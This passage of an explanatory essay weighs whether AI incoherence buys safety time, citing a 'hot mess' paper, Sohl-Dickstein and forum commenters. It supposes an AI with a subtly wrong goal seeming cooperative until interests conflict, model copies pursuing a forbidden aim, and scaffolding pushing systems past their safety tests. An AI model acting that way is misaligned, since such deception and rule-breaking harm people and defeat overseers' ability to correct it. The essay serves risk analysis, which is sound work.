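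### Whether it matters how coherence arrives

Some people think arguments about present models miss the point. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argued that coherence and agency are closely related to the general ability to plan, act and adapt without needing many examples, and that they might come from larger language models, a scaffold, new training methods or a different kind of system altogether. The commenter said that how and when this happens was not a crux, meaning that the answer would not change their view of the danger. They added that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to cooperate and pursue long, complicated goals coherently to get anything useful done.

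Another participant accepted that a system could be better than most people at most tasks and still be unable to break a new problem down into problems it knows how to solve. But such a system couldn't do original work that requires long chains of reasoning, which is the work AI companies want to automate. The participant therefore thought this possibility had little practical importance.

This argument is persuasive about persistence, because a year-long research project needs something to keep it on course. It is less persuasive about goals that stay the same across situations, since an agent can persist without them. Even a commenter who thought that, if AGI comes soon, the chance of losing any human future is over 80% doubted that minds must increasingly devote their projects to one grand purpose.

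Timing matters too, even if AI systems are certain to become coherent eventually. Optimists hope that visible, partial failures will give people time and data. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a coherent AI with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until its interests conflicted with ours, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. Companies would have a commercial reason to fix the failures they saw, and regulators could respond to actual accidents.

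One participant in the 2026 discussion recommended STAMP, an existing safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, not just as breakdowns of individual parts. Engineers applying it to the nuclear plant would ask why a distracted operator could cause a meltdown at all. The commenter who proposed multiplying intelligence by coherence also hoped to use "hot-mess AIs" to end the period of acute risk. This commenter expected AIs to be about as messy as humans at first, so the hope didn't depend on incoherence lasting forever.

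Even if incoherence gives developers more time, the first dangerous system would still differ from the ones they had studied. Studying an AI that drifts off task may teach people how to keep it on task, but not how to stop one that deliberately pursues the wrong task. If developers fix each visible failure by making their systems more persistent, they may also remove the incoherence that gave them that time.

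### What would justify more comfort or less

It would be reassuring if several generations of models trained specifically for consistency still became inconsistent on long tasks, because the cause would then more likely be a lasting difficulty than a lack of effort by developers. Researchers could also give many copies of a model shared notes, a voting system and several weeks in which they could pursue a forbidden aim in a simulation. If the copies still worked against one another, scaffolding would be less likely to remove the protection that incoherence now provides.

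Success at long tasks could also be reassuring if the agents dropped their aims when their assignments ended. If agents did excellent research for months at a time, and careful tests found no goal that they pursued across unrelated projects, that would be evidence that useful work doesn't require goals that persist across situations. If performance collapsed without such goals, that would be evidence that useful work does require them.

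Sohl-Dickstein's own warning sign is intelligence and coherence starting to rise together. He thought sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. More capable models already have more consistent preferences, but a similar trend in misconduct would be much more worrying. If separate copies of a model that could not communicate broke rules for the same purpose in unrelated tasks, and did so more often with each generation, neither kind of comfort would be justified.

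A large improvement in coherence from scaffolding alone would also be bad news. Someone could then make a released model more coherent by adding scaffolding, and safety tests of the original model would not have covered the combined system.
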